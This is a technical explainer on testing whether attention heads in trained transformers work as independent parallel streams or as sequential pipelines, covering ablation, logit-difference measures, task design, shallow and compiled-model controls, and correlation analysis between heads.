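# Testing whether attention heads in a trained transformer form independent processing streams or a sequential pipeline

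## What streams and pipelines of attention heads are

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, digits or other symbols), passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a score for every token that could come next. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence. When a trained transformer adds two numbers or follows a path through a graph, several heads usually contribute, and they can divide the work in two broad ways. The heads form parallel streams if each does a separate piece and the results are added together at the end. They form a pipeline if a head in a later layer depends on the output of an earlier one. Both kinds of model can give the same answers on every input, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model. The difference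 matters when explaining a model because a stream can be studied by itself, while a late stage of a pipeline makes little sense without the stages before it.

### The parts of a transformer

Each place in the sequence is a position. The model first turns the token at each position into a vector, its embedding, and every layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) gives a compact equation for one position at layer $l$ with $H$ heads:

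$$x_l = x_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

Here $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ and $m_l$ is the output of the feed-forward layer, which in most models comes after the heads and receives their output too. Heads move information between positions, while the feed-forward layer transforms the vector at each position separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a textbook description of this division. Applying the equation layer after layer shows that the final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every head and feed-forward layer in the model.

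A head has four weight matrices. It multiplies the vector at each position by $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ measures how well the two match, and a softmax function turns these scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. In a language model, position $i$ may attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The head then averages the values with those weights and multiplies the result by the output matrix $W_O$:

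$$a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

A head's queries and keys determine where it takes information from, and its values and output determine what information it moves. An earlier head can therefore affect a later one by changing its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call all three effects composition, and a later section explains how to estimate its strength from the weights.

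### Why the architecture allows both

All heads in layer $l$ start from the same vectors, those that layer $l-1$ left behind. No head's output appears in the input of another head in its own layer. Standard code hides this, because it stacks the results of all heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, which looks like mixing. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and show that the product is simply a sum:

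$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^{h}\, r^{h}$$

where $r^h$ is the weighted average of values from head $h$. Two heads in one layer cannot form a pipeline within a single pass through the model, whatever the training.

Heads can use the results of heads in earlier layers. The input of a head in layer 5, for example, is a sum that includes the output of every head in layers 1 to 4. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares this arrangement to a straight-line program, in which each line can use the variables set by all previous lines. But a head's task can be independent of the tasks in earlier layers even though their results are available to it, as *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) points out. The residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and a typical head works with 64 or 128, so an earlier head can easily write in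 directions that a later head does not read. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) also notes that a later head receives only the sum, so it cannot select the output of, say, layer 3, which the layers in between may have obscured.

Both extremes can be built. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) proves, for a simplified kind of transformer, that two models can run side by side inside a third, which has as many heads as the two combined and is only as deep as the deeper one. Each half could be a long pipeline and still be independent of the other. In the attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues, a two-layer model whose heads do not compose is equivalent to a one-layer model with more heads.

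Training decides where between the extremes a model ends up. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, put the question in one line of algebra. Let $g_i(x)$ be what layer $i$ adds to the vector $x$. Then

$$\delta_{ij}(x) = g_j\big(x + g_i(x)\big) - g_j(x)$$

is the change in layer $j$'s contribution due to the presence of layer $i$. If it is zero, the two layers merely stand one after the other. Kim and Lim followed this quantity through the training of seven public language models. In the smallest, Pythia-410M, its size relative to the later layer's whole contribution rose from 0.35 at initialisation to 0.62 at the end, for adjacent pairs of layers. The part that requires six adjacent layers at once rose from 0.02 to 0.98. (These are ratios of lengths, which can exceed one, and not shares of the contribution.) All seven models showed an increase. The starting value deserves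 as much attention as the rise: an untrained network, which can do nothing useful, already has layers that affect one another. So a nonzero dependence is weak evidence of a learned pipeline unless it also matters for the task.

Kim and Lim measured whole layers, so their results don't show which heads were responsible. Those heads may also differ between copies of one model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared transformers with the same architecture but different random starting weights, and found that heads in the middle layers varied most between them.

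### Four organisations

In a dependency graph of the heads, each head is a node, and an arrow runs from head A to head B if B needs A's output to do its part of the task.

In *parallel streams that split the task*, arrows run from the input to each head and from each head to the answer, but not between heads. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) gives the example of a three-head model for five-digit addition. The model developed three attention patterns that did not overlap, and removing any one head made it worse. A stream can also be a group of heads with arrows between them but none to other groups.

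A *pseudo-ensemble* has the same graph, but every head computes the same thing, so the sum works like a repeated vote. The term comes from *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?* by Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025), who trained a one-layer model with 16 heads to decide whether a string contains more 1s than 0s. About half of the heads each carried nearly the whole answer, rather than splitting the task so that one counted 0s and another counted 1s. A linear classifier given only one such head's output was right more than 98% of the time. About 40% of the heads were close to useless.

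Another measure in the same experiment gave a very different result. When Zsámboki and colleagues switched off all heads but one and kept the model's own output layer, accuracy was at chance for 15 of the 16 heads, and only the full set reached a perfect score. The output layer gave most heads a strong bias towards one answer, and these biases cancelled only when the outputs of all the heads were added together. The biases also helped the model predict the end-of-sequence token, a second and much easier task. Anyone who calls the heads an "ensemble" should therefore say whether they mean the information present in each head or the information the model can use from that head alone. The distinction between an ensemble and splitting is not sharp either. In the addition study, a model with four heads had two with matching attention patterns, but removing one of the two still hurt performance,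 so they seemed to share a single job.

In a *pipeline that hands on intermediate results*, the arrows run from the input to A, from A to B, and from B to the answer. A's output may not contribute to the answer until B has processed it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Removing either component makes the completion fail. The best-known example in which A and B are both attention heads involves the induction head, which continues repeated text and is covered in a later section.

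One attention head may also affect a later one through a feed-forward layer. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) tests for this in two-layer sorting models by deleting the first attention layer's output from the residual stream after the first feed-forward layer reads it. The second attention layer then receives that output only as processed by the feed-forward layer. Some of the trained models failed after this deletion, including two whose second attention layer also read other parts of the residual stream.

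The fourth organisation is *refinement*, a pipeline in which each stage receives the current estimate of the answer and adds a correction. The graph therefore has arrows from each stage to the next and from each stage to the answer. The idea is older than the transformer. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposed that groups of successive layers improve their estimates of the same features rather than computing new ones at each step. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) found that the first few layers of residual networks tended to build new representations, while higher layers refined them. Refinement is easy to confuse with a pseudo-ensemble spread over several layers, since both consist of many small additions in favour of the answer. In refinement, unlike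 in a pseudo-ensemble, a later addition would change if the estimate before it were different.

Real models mix streams and pipelines. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems and recorded how much each later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers' contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little, although the second-half layers were just as important for the model's prediction. The early layers therefore appear to build on each other, while the late ones appear to adjust the prediction mostly independently.

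Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, studied Pythia-410M among other models and concluded that most layers act like members of an ensemble, though no single account fits all of them. Part of their evidence is that the middle layers make small changes of similar size and that neighbouring changes point in nearly unrelated directions. The angle between two changes does not show whether the second would have been the same without the first, so these findings do not necessarily contradict the strong dependence that Kim and Lim found in the same model. Removing layers tests for that dependence more directly.

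It is therefore better to ask which heads depend on which others, on which inputs, and how much, because "streams or pipeline?" is too coarse a question for a whole model. Inputs matter because some connections may be important only rarely. For this reason, Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect over their prompts instead of the average.

### Parallel heads and parallel positions

A single head can do parallel work, because a layer applies each of its heads at every position at the same time and each position has its own query. Suppose a model with one head per layer is writing the sum of two five-digit numbers. The head can attend to the two tens digits at the position that predicts the tens digit, and to the two hundreds digits at the position that predicts the hundreds digit. An experimenter who removes the head at every position destroys all of these separate computations together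 and may mistake them for one indivisible step. The nodes of the dependency graph should therefore be heads at particular positions.

Positions also limit how long a pipeline can be. Consider a running counter, in which each position adds its own token to the count so far and passes the total to its neighbour. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) works through this case. A layer updates all positions at once from the previous layer's vectors, so a total newly computed at one position reaches the next position only one layer later. A sequence of $L$ tokens needs $L-1$ such handoffs and hence at least $L-1$ layers. That bound holds for the running counter and not for counting in general, because a head at the last position can gather information from all the tokens in a single layer. The fact that people count one item after another is thus no evidence that a transformer does. (A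 model that writes a long answer has one more way to hand on a result, since each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass.)

### Measuring the effect on the answer

Every test in the following sections changes something inside the model and asks what happened to the answer, which requires a measure. The model multiplies the final vector by one weight vector $u_t$ for each possible token $t$, and the result is the token's score, or logit. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one:

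$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{right}) - \text{logit}(\text{wrong}) = (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot x_{\text{final}}$$

The final vector is a sum of component outputs, which *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) breaks down to single heads. The logit difference is therefore also a sum, with one term for each head. This is only approximate because most models rescale the final vector by a factor that depends on all components together. A head's term is its direct effect. The first stage of a pipeline may be necessary even if its direct effect is zero.

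Accuracy, the share of right answers, discards most of this information. Suppose three heads contribute 2, 1.5 and 1.5 to a logit difference of 5. Removing any one leaves at least 3, so the answer stays right and accuracy does not change, while removing all three produces a tie. Judged by accuracy, the heads look like backups for one another. If the rest of the model instead contributes −4, the total is 1, and removing any one head makes the answer wrong, so each head looks like a necessary step in a pipeline. The heads' contributions simply add in both cases, and the results differ only because the total starts closer to zero, the threshold for a right answer, in the second case.

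*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that an intervention can cut the logit difference by about half while flipping almost none of the model's predictions. Probability is continuous, but it also reflects changes in logits unevenly. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that probability can miss heads that make the right answer less likely.

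Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a weakness of the logit difference. It can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, even if the right answer's logit did not rise. If a model starts out confidently wrong, almost any damage that flattens its output will look like an improvement. It helps to check the two logits separately and to keep accuracy for the final question of whether the model still does the task.

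### What each organisation predicts

The table compares two heads that both matter for the task, with effects measured by logit difference. "Cut connection" means changing what the later head receives from the earlier one while leaving everything else in place. Two heads in the same layer have no such connection. The entries assume that no other component compensates for a removed head. Where this self-repair occurs, the effect of removing one head understates its contribution, and removing both can reduce the logit difference by more than the sum of the single removals, even if the heads are parallel.

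| Organisation | Correlation between the heads' outputs | Removing one head | Removing both heads | Cut connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel streams that split the task | Low, if the subtasks vary independently | Loss of that head's part of the task; the rest stays intact | About the sum of the two single drops | No change |
| Pseudo-ensemble | High | Small drop across all inputs | About the sum; accuracy may hold until most of the heads are gone | No change |
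| Pipeline that hands on results | High or low, depending on what the later head does with its input | Large drop for either head | Less than the sum, since each head is of little use without the other | Large drop, close to that from removing the earlier head |
| Pipeline that refines one estimate | High between successive estimates; corrections may correlate weakly or negatively | Moderate drop; later stages repair part of an early loss | More than the sum, if the second head would have corrected for the loss of the first | Moderate drop, because the later correction no longer fits the error |

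## Choosing the task, the models and the controls

A task that one layer can solve is a poor choice for studying pipelines because it doesn't require one. A deep model may still build a pipeline, but that only shows what happened in one training run. Tests can also give wrong answers, and nobody will notice the errors on a model whose organisation is unknown. Before measuring any heads, researchers therefore need a task whose depth requirements are understood and control models for which the right answer is known in advance.

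### Does the task force depth?

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, designed the *retrieval problem* to require several layers. The input contains pairs of symbols that form a chain, from $x_0$ to $x_1$, from $x_1$ to $x_2$ and so on, and it ends with $x_0$. The model must give $x_D$, the symbol $D$ steps along. In a version for language models, Alice's home is in Switzerland, Bob shares it with her, Charlie lives with Bob and David with Charlie, and the model must name the country where David lives. Several chains share each prompt, so the model can't simply name the only country it has seen. (A close relative, k-hop lookup, has its own depth bound and its own section later.)

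Muşat's lower bound on the number of layers comes from tracking the information that each position can hold. Before the first layer, a position holds two pieces: its symbol and a label for the pair it belongs to. The proof then makes two simplifying assumptions. A position can attend only to positions with which it already shares a piece, and it copies everything it finds there. Each position therefore always holds an unbroken stretch of the chain, and layer $t$ can lengthen that stretch by at most $3^{t-1}$ pieces at each end. After $t$ layers the longest possible stretch is

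$$\big(3^{t-1} + 1\big) + 2 \cdot 3^{t-1} = 3^t + 1$$

pieces. The final position needs all $2D+1$ pieces from $x_0$ to $x_D$, which gives

$$t \ge \log_3(2D).$$

Five steps need at least three layers, and 40 steps need at least four.

The bound is only a guide and does not hold for every transformer. A head can attend equally to all positions without sharing anything with them, which the first assumption rules out. In other respects the bound is too low, because it ignores limited capacity and the fact that positions cannot look ahead. For $D=1$, the task of an induction head, it allows a single layer. But a 2022 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread notes that induction heads do not occur in one-layer models, because they need the output of a head in an earlier layer.

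Muşat also trained 128 small models with one to eight layers and eight heads per layer. Half of them had to output the whole chain for $D=5$, and the later symbols needed more layers. The other half had to output only the last symbol for $D=3$, and all of these failed, including the eight-layer models, which had far more depth than the bound requires. A model's failure is therefore weak evidence that the task is beyond its depth. The evidence is stronger if a deeper model succeeds after the same training.

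### Several training runs

A task that requires depth doesn't determine which circuit a model learns. Muşat trained three models with 12 layers and one head per layer on the three-step problem. All three solved it with an error below 0.01, and most of their heads did nothing useful. In each model the first useful head linked the two symbols of every pair, but after that the circuits were very different. Each used four heads, although three would have been enough. In the first model, for example, one head could have done the work of those in layers 7 and 11.

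Muşat found these circuits by reading attention maps, then checked them by replacing the maps with idealised ones in which each useful head attended only to its intended position. The error stayed below 0.05. Disabling any one useful head other than the first as well raised the error to between 0.17 and 0.89. Disabling the first, by making its attention uniform, raised it only to between 0.05 and 0.1. This is a small effect for the first stage of a pipeline, probably because the first head helps later heads find the right position, and the idealised maps had already fixed where those heads would look.

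Someone who studied only one trained model could have taken any of the three circuits for the only solution. The same architecture should therefore be trained from several random starting points, or seeds, and every test repeated on each. If 30% of runs produce a certain organisation, three seeds will miss it about a third of the time ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$), and eight seeds about 6% of the time. Three seeds are enough to show that solutions vary, but too few to estimate how often each one occurs.

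### The shallow control

The simplest control is a one-layer model with as many heads as the deeper model has in total. Its heads cannot read one another's output, so if it learns the task, the task does not need a pipeline of heads, though the deeper model may have learned one anyway. If the one-layer model fails, the task may need depth, but the training may also have failed, or the heads may be too narrow. Trying several learning rates and widths helps before drawing a conclusion.

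A third model, with one layer and one head, separates the need for a second head from the need for a second layer. Extra width cannot always replace a second head. *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One* proves that an attention-only model with one layer and one head, however wide, cannot solve the endpoint selection task on any directed graph that contains a cycle.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained all three kinds of model. The task is a simplified version of completing "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model reads two different names, then one of them again, then a marker, and must answer with the name that appeared only once. With six names, there are $6 \times 5 \times 2 = 60$ possible sequences. The models have no feed-forward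 layers and no normalisation, and their residual stream has only eight dimensions.

| Model | Result | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | About 50% probability on each of the two names | The head attends about equally to both and cannot separate them |
| One layer, two heads | 100% accuracy | The model adds the outputs of two heads with different roles |
| Two layers, one head each | Similar to the two-head model | The second head uses what the first one wrote |

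In the one-layer model with two heads, head 0 attends to the first two names and raises the scores of both. Head 1 gives, on average, half of its attention to the repeated mention and almost a quarter to each of the first two names, so the repeated name gets about three quarters across its two mentions. Head 1's output mostly points along the direction of the right name minus the wrong one. If head 0 adds 1 to both names and head 1 adds 1 to the right name and −1 to the wrong one, the right name's total is 2 and the wrong one's is 0. Adhikari cautions that the division between the heads is not complete, since head 1 also raises the right name by itself.

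The attention pattern of head 1 is easy to overinterpret. Adhikari reports that, of the first two names, the head attends to the one that is not repeated. But the query at the marker is the same in every sequence, and each key depends only on its name and position, so for a given ordered pair of names, the ratio of attention between them cannot change with the name that follows. The switch can appear only in averages over many names. One layer is enough here because the model never has to compare the names before it adds the outputs.

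In the two-layer model, the first head also gathers information at the position of the repeated name, and the second head reads it from there. Adhikari tested this by subtracting the first head's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values. Accuracy fell by about 100 percentage points for queries, 93 for values and 27 for keys, so the second head clearly depends on the first. The drop for queries is suspiciously large, though, because it leaves accuracy near zero, and picking one of the six names at random would give 17%. The subtraction probably removed information and also gave the second head an input unlike any in its training.

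Both organisations thus solve the same 60 sequences. Without the shallow control, someone might wrongly conclude from the two-layer model that the task needs composition.

### Comparing models of equal size

Adding heads usually adds weights, so a better result may come from the extra capacity. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2025), in *Beyond Parallelism*, avoided this by giving four-layer models 1, 4, 8 or 16 heads per layer while keeping the total width at 64. The number of weights stayed the same, and the heads narrowed from 64 dimensions to 4. The models either copied a sequence of 100 random tokens or shifted it by one place.

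The comparison used two measures computed from the attention maps. *Mixing time* is the average number of steps a random walker takes to reach the last position, moving according to the combined attention of all heads in a layer. *Minimax fidelity* is the lowest peak strength among the signals travelling from each position to the last one. In the second layer of the copying models, mixing time fell from about 78 steps with one head to 3.7 with four. In the fourth layer of the shifting models, it barely changed, from 43 steps with one head to 42 with sixteen, so more heads did not help everywhere.

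*Beyond Parallelism* also compares the combined fidelity of the heads with that of the best single head. In the eight-head shifting model, the combined fidelity was higher in the first three layers (0.72 against 0.49 in the second, for example). In the eight-head copying model, it was lower in the first three layers and higher only in the fourth.

These results provide little evidence about pipelines. The walker can follow head 1's attention on one step and head 2's on the next within a single layer, but in a real pass through the model, each layer applies its heads only once and no head receives the output of another head in that layer. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde also reports no task accuracy, so it is unclear whether faster mixing made any model better at its task. If the model copies position by position, it doesn't need attention, because each position already holds its own answer. Keeping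 model size equal is still a good rule for comparing models with different numbers of heads, but accuracy should be measured alongside the attention maps.

### Tasks with a known answer

A test for pipelines should detect a pipeline when the task requires one, but not when the task rules one out. The second case needs a task made of two unrelated subtasks, such as reporting both the number of As in a string and whether its last two symbols match. Neither result helps compute the other, so two heads that each do one subtask should pass every test for parallel streams.

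For the first case, the task can compose two functions, so that the model must find $f(x)$ before it can find $g(f(x))$. The functions must change from one input to the next. If $f$ and $g$ are fixed and $x$ has ten possible values, the model can memorise ten answers without computing $f(x)$. Muşat prevents this in the small models by drawing new random vectors as symbols for every sequence.

Muşat's set of prompts also includes a case that mixes parallel and sequential steps. The prompt defines several functions by listing their values, then gives new names to some functions and numbers. To work out $f(i)$, the model has to find which function $f$ stands for and which number $i$ stands for, then look up the value. The two searches can run in parallel, but the lookup needs both results. A good set of tests should recover exactly this graph of dependencies.

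A dependency in the data does not guarantee a dependency between heads. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained models on five random sources whose outputs were merged into single tokens. In one experiment the sources formed a chain, where each source's behaviour depended on the outputs of those before it. The models still represented the five sources separately. Each token reveals what all five sources produced, so the model can follow each source without first working out an intermediate result. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this work to sources that influence each other, and finds that an experimenter can still change the model's estimate for one source without changing its estimates for the others.

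### When do two sources need two heads?

Two unrelated subtasks don't always need two heads, either. The clearest theory on this point concerns Mess3, a random source with three hidden states and three output symbols. Each symbol is a clue to the hidden state at that moment, and the clue loses value as the source moves on. If $x$ is the probability of moving to any particular other state, a symbol $n$ places back has influence proportional to

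$$\zeta^n, \qquad \zeta = 1 - 3x.$$

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that a one-layer model with one head learns this pattern when $\zeta$ is positive, with attention that falls off as $\zeta^n$ and barely depends on which symbols appear. When $\zeta$ is negative, the influence changes sign at every step. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a model with one head predicts worse. With two heads, one handles even distances and the other odd distances, and they write in opposite directions. The two heads work in parallel, but neither has a subtask that makes sense alone.

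Simplex, the research group several of these researchers belong to, then published a prediction before running the experiment. The prediction was about transformers trained on two independent Mess3 sources at once.

| $\zeta$ of the two sources | Predicted number of heads | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | The same attention pattern serves both |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 | Each source needs its own pattern |
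| 0.7 and −0.3 | 3 | The negative source needs two heads of its own |
| 0.7 and −0.7 | 2 | The sources can share both heads |

In the last case, one head can attend to even distances and the other to odd distances. Both heads write the same vector for the first source and opposite vectors for the second. However, the probability $x$ cannot exceed one half, so $\zeta$ cannot fall below −0.5, and no Mess3 source can have $\zeta = -0.7$. The experiment would need values such as 0.4 and −0.4.

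The later paper by Shai and colleagues comes close to testing the prediction but does not settle it. Three of its five sources were Mess3 with identical settings. Tracking all combinations of hidden states together would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each source separately takes 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions explained 95% of the variation in the residual stream, so the models kept the sources apart. But separate directions in the residual stream do not imply separate heads. The main models had three heads per layer with 40 dimensions each, so a single head could write to all ten directions. The separation also appeared in the token embeddings, before any head had acted. By the reasoning behind the prediction, the three identical sources could also all share a head.

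Testing the prediction would take little compute. It requires training one-layer models with one, two, three and four heads for each pair of sources, using several seeds, and recording the loss for each source. The number of heads at which the loss stops improving can then be compared with the table. Publishing the predicted numbers beforehand also helps because it is easy to invent an explanation for almost any attention pattern after seeing it.

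### Compiled models

There is always some doubt about what a trained model has learned. A compiler removes that doubt by turning a program directly into weights. The best-known is Tracr (2023), which compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Operations that select positions and average over them become attention heads, and operations on a single position become feed-forward layers, so the program determines which heads depend on which others.

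At least three programs are worth compiling. One should contain two independent heads in the same layer, and another should contain a head that needs an earlier head's output. The third should contain two independent heads in different layers, which is possible if the later head reads something that a feed-forward layer computed from the token alone. Any test that infers dependence just from a head being in a later layer will fail on this third program.

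A test must pass on compiled models, but passing doesn't show that it will work on trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, which makes the weights much tidier than those of a trained model. Compiled models also lack the spare heads and self-repair that make removal experiments hard to interpret. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of models, narrows this gap by training transformers so that their internal parts follow a known circuit. Their weights come from gradient descent and look more natural, but their match to the circuit has to be checked.

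### Input pairs, held-out data and separate losses

The inputs need as much design as the models, because if two inputs differ in many ways, any of those differences could explain a change in a head's output. Shai and colleagues used a *vary-one* procedure, in which they fixed the symbols of four sources, varied the fifth, and subtracted the average for each fixed setting. This left only the variation due to the fifth source. The five sources occupied 14 dimensions when counted one by one and 12 when pooled, so they overlapped only a little. The same procedure works on the output of a single head. It requires sources that can vary independently, so for chained sources they had to use regression instead.

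In a pipeline, changing an intermediate result usually changes the answer too, but careful wording can keep the answer fixed. Suppose Alice and Carol both live in Berlin. Changing "Bob lives with Alice" to "Bob lives with Carol" changes the intermediate person but not the city where Bob lives. A head whose output changes between the two prompts carries information about the person. The reverse pair keeps Alice as the intermediate person but moves her to Paris, which changes the city. In digit addition, one can similarly change whether a column receives a carry without changing the two digits in that column.

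Testing on held-out data shows whether the model learned a rule. Adhikari included all 60 sequences in every training batch, so the model could in principle have achieved its perfect score by memorising 60 answers. Holding out random sequences helps, but holding out whole combinations is a stricter test. For example, one could train on every name but never show John and Mary together, then test on that pair.

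Finally, each subtask should have its own loss. In a task with two independent parts, removing a head that serves one part should raise that part's loss and leave the other unchanged, which a single total would hide. Separate losses also show the order in which a model learns the subtasks. In every model that Muşat trained to output the whole chain, the loss fell for $x_1$ first, then for $x_2$, and so on. In a 24-layer model, the heads that find $x_1$ appeared abruptly after about 450 passes through the data, and the heads for later steps then appeared one at a time and reused the $x_1$ heads. We would expect this if the later steps depend on the earlier ones, but the order of learning alone would not prove it, because a model can also learn the easier of two independent subtasks first.

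Training on these separate losses directly rewards a model for outputting every intermediate symbol, so the model may build a pipeline that training on the final answer alone would not have produced. Muşat's models could not learn the task without these losses. When a model can, it is better to train it on the final answer alone and use the intermediate results only for measurement.

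## Correlation between heads and what it can show

The easiest test is to run the unmodified model on many inputs and look for heads whose outputs rise and fall together. Two such heads may do the same job, one may use the other's output, or both may respond to the same feature of the input. Holding features fixed rules out some of these explanations, but correlation alone cannot establish that one head depends on another.

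### Building the matrix

Take a task with two possible answers, "4" and "5". On input $n$, head $h$ contributes

$$c_h(n) = (u_4 - u_5) \cdot a_h(n)$$

to the logit difference, where $a_h(n)$ is its output at the position that predicts the answer. The direction here is always 4 minus 5, whichever answer is right. The alternative, right minus wrong, gives a different picture. Suppose two heads each add exactly 1 to the right answer on every input. Measured as right minus wrong, their contributions never vary, so their correlation is undefined. Measured as 4 minus 5, they switch between 1 and −1 together and correlate perfectly. The fixed direction shows whether heads agree about the answer, while right minus wrong shows whether they are strong and weak on the same inputs.

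The correlation between heads $g$ and $h$ is the usual Pearson coefficient:

$$r_{gh} = \frac{\sum_n (c_g(n) - \bar c_g)(c_h(n) - \bar c_h)}{\sqrt{\sum_n (c_g(n) - \bar c_g)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_n (c_h(n) - \bar c_h)^2}}$$

These values form a matrix with one row and one column per head. The matrix is symmetric, so it doesn't show which head in a pair might feed the other. Only the order of the layers constrains the direction, because a head can feed only heads in later layers.

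The next step is to repeat the calculation with the right answer held fixed, building one matrix from the inputs whose answer is 4 and another from those whose answer is 5. Known features, such as input length, can be held fixed in the same way. If there are too many combinations to group, one can fit a regression that predicts each head's contribution from the features, then correlate the residuals. Regression removes only the effects included in its formula, so grouping is safer when there are enough inputs for each group.

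Holding the model's own answer fixed, for example by keeping only the inputs it got right, is a mistake because it can create a correlation between unconnected heads. Suppose two such heads are each right 90% of the time, and other heads settle every disagreement correctly. The model then fails only when both heads are wrong. Dropping those failures creates a correlation of −0.10 between the heads among inputs with the same right answer, because whenever one head is wrong on a remaining input, the other must be right. Holding fixed something that the earlier head computes perfectly may stop that head's contribution from varying, which leaves nothing to correlate.

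Clustering turns the correlation matrix into groups of heads. A common method treats $1 - r$ as the distance between two heads and repeatedly merges the closest groups. Using $1 - |r|$ instead also groups together heads with strong negative correlations, which makes sense when looking for a shared input but not when looking for heads that make the same contribution.

Some correlations will be large by chance. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated heads usually correlate between −0.06 and 0.06. A model with 128 heads has 8,128 pairs, so about 400 would fall outside that range even if no heads were related. One can shuffle the inputs separately for each head, within each group, and rebuild the matrix to see what chance produces. Checking that the same clusters appear in both halves of the data also helps.

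### Which quantity to correlate

Logit contributions are only one choice, and heads that look alike on one measure can look unrelated on another.

| Quantity | What it is sensitive to | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | Where heads take information from | Differences in what they write |
| Output vectors | Everything heads write, including information for later heads | Whether the model uses that information |
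| Logit contributions | Direct support for an answer | Early stages of a pipeline with no direct effect |
| Errors | Shared causes of mistakes | Any dependence in a model that makes no mistakes |

Similar attention maps are weak evidence that heads perform similar functions. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) found that nearly all heads in the last layers of a model had similar attention maps, but their outputs differed. One head gave similar vectors to identical tokens anywhere in the text, while the others mostly linked tokens less than 50 positions apart.

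Output vectors have many dimensions, so comparing them requires a generalisation of Pearson correlation. One such generalisation, canonical correlation analysis, finds the direction in each head's vectors that makes the two correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs of directions. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) uses it to compare the query vectors of heads over many questions, and notes that with one dimension per head it reduces to the absolute value of Pearson's coefficient. It therefore gives the same value for positive and negative correlations of equal strength. The method can also find correlations in noise. With two 64-dimensional heads and 128 or fewer inputs, some pair of directions will always correlate perfectly.

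Another option is to predict one head from several others. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a second reference head improved the predictions most, and that more than four added little. It also found links between distant layers, though these were weaker than those between nearby layers. Such links alone are not evidence of a pipeline, because all heads read from the same residual stream and may pick up the same information.

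Errors matter most when testing for a pseudo-ensemble. If three heads are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. If they always fail on the same inputs, the vote is no better than one head. Correlating the heads' errors across inputs that share the same correct answer shows which case they are closer to.

The choice of measure also affects which heads a researcher selects for further study. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) removed six heads at a time, chosen by their push towards an answer, by the size of their contribution, or by a score that combined the two. It selected heads separately for correct positive and correct negative answers. Removing the heads chosen by push alone for the negatives lowered performance the most, but the model then gave 273 fewer correct positives and 47 more correct negatives.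 A strong push on one kind of answer therefore did not show that the model needed those heads for it. Removing any of the sets had a small effect, lowering the F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) by 0.007 to 0.015.

### Two heads can correlate without a connection

Suppose two heads each report whether a number is positive or negative. Call the true sign $S$, which is 1 or −1 equally often, and the reports $X$ and $Y$. Each head is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The reports agree if both are right ($0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$) or both are wrong ($0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$), so they agree 82% of the time and disagree 18% of the time. Both average zero and have a variance of one, which makes their correlation

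$$r_{XY} = 0.82 - 0.18 = 0.64.$$

Among inputs with $S = 1$, each head still makes mistakes, but one head's mistake no longer helps predict the other's output, so the correlation is zero. The original correlation of 0.64 came entirely from the sign. More accurate heads would correlate more strongly without any connection between them, reaching 0.96 at 99% accuracy.

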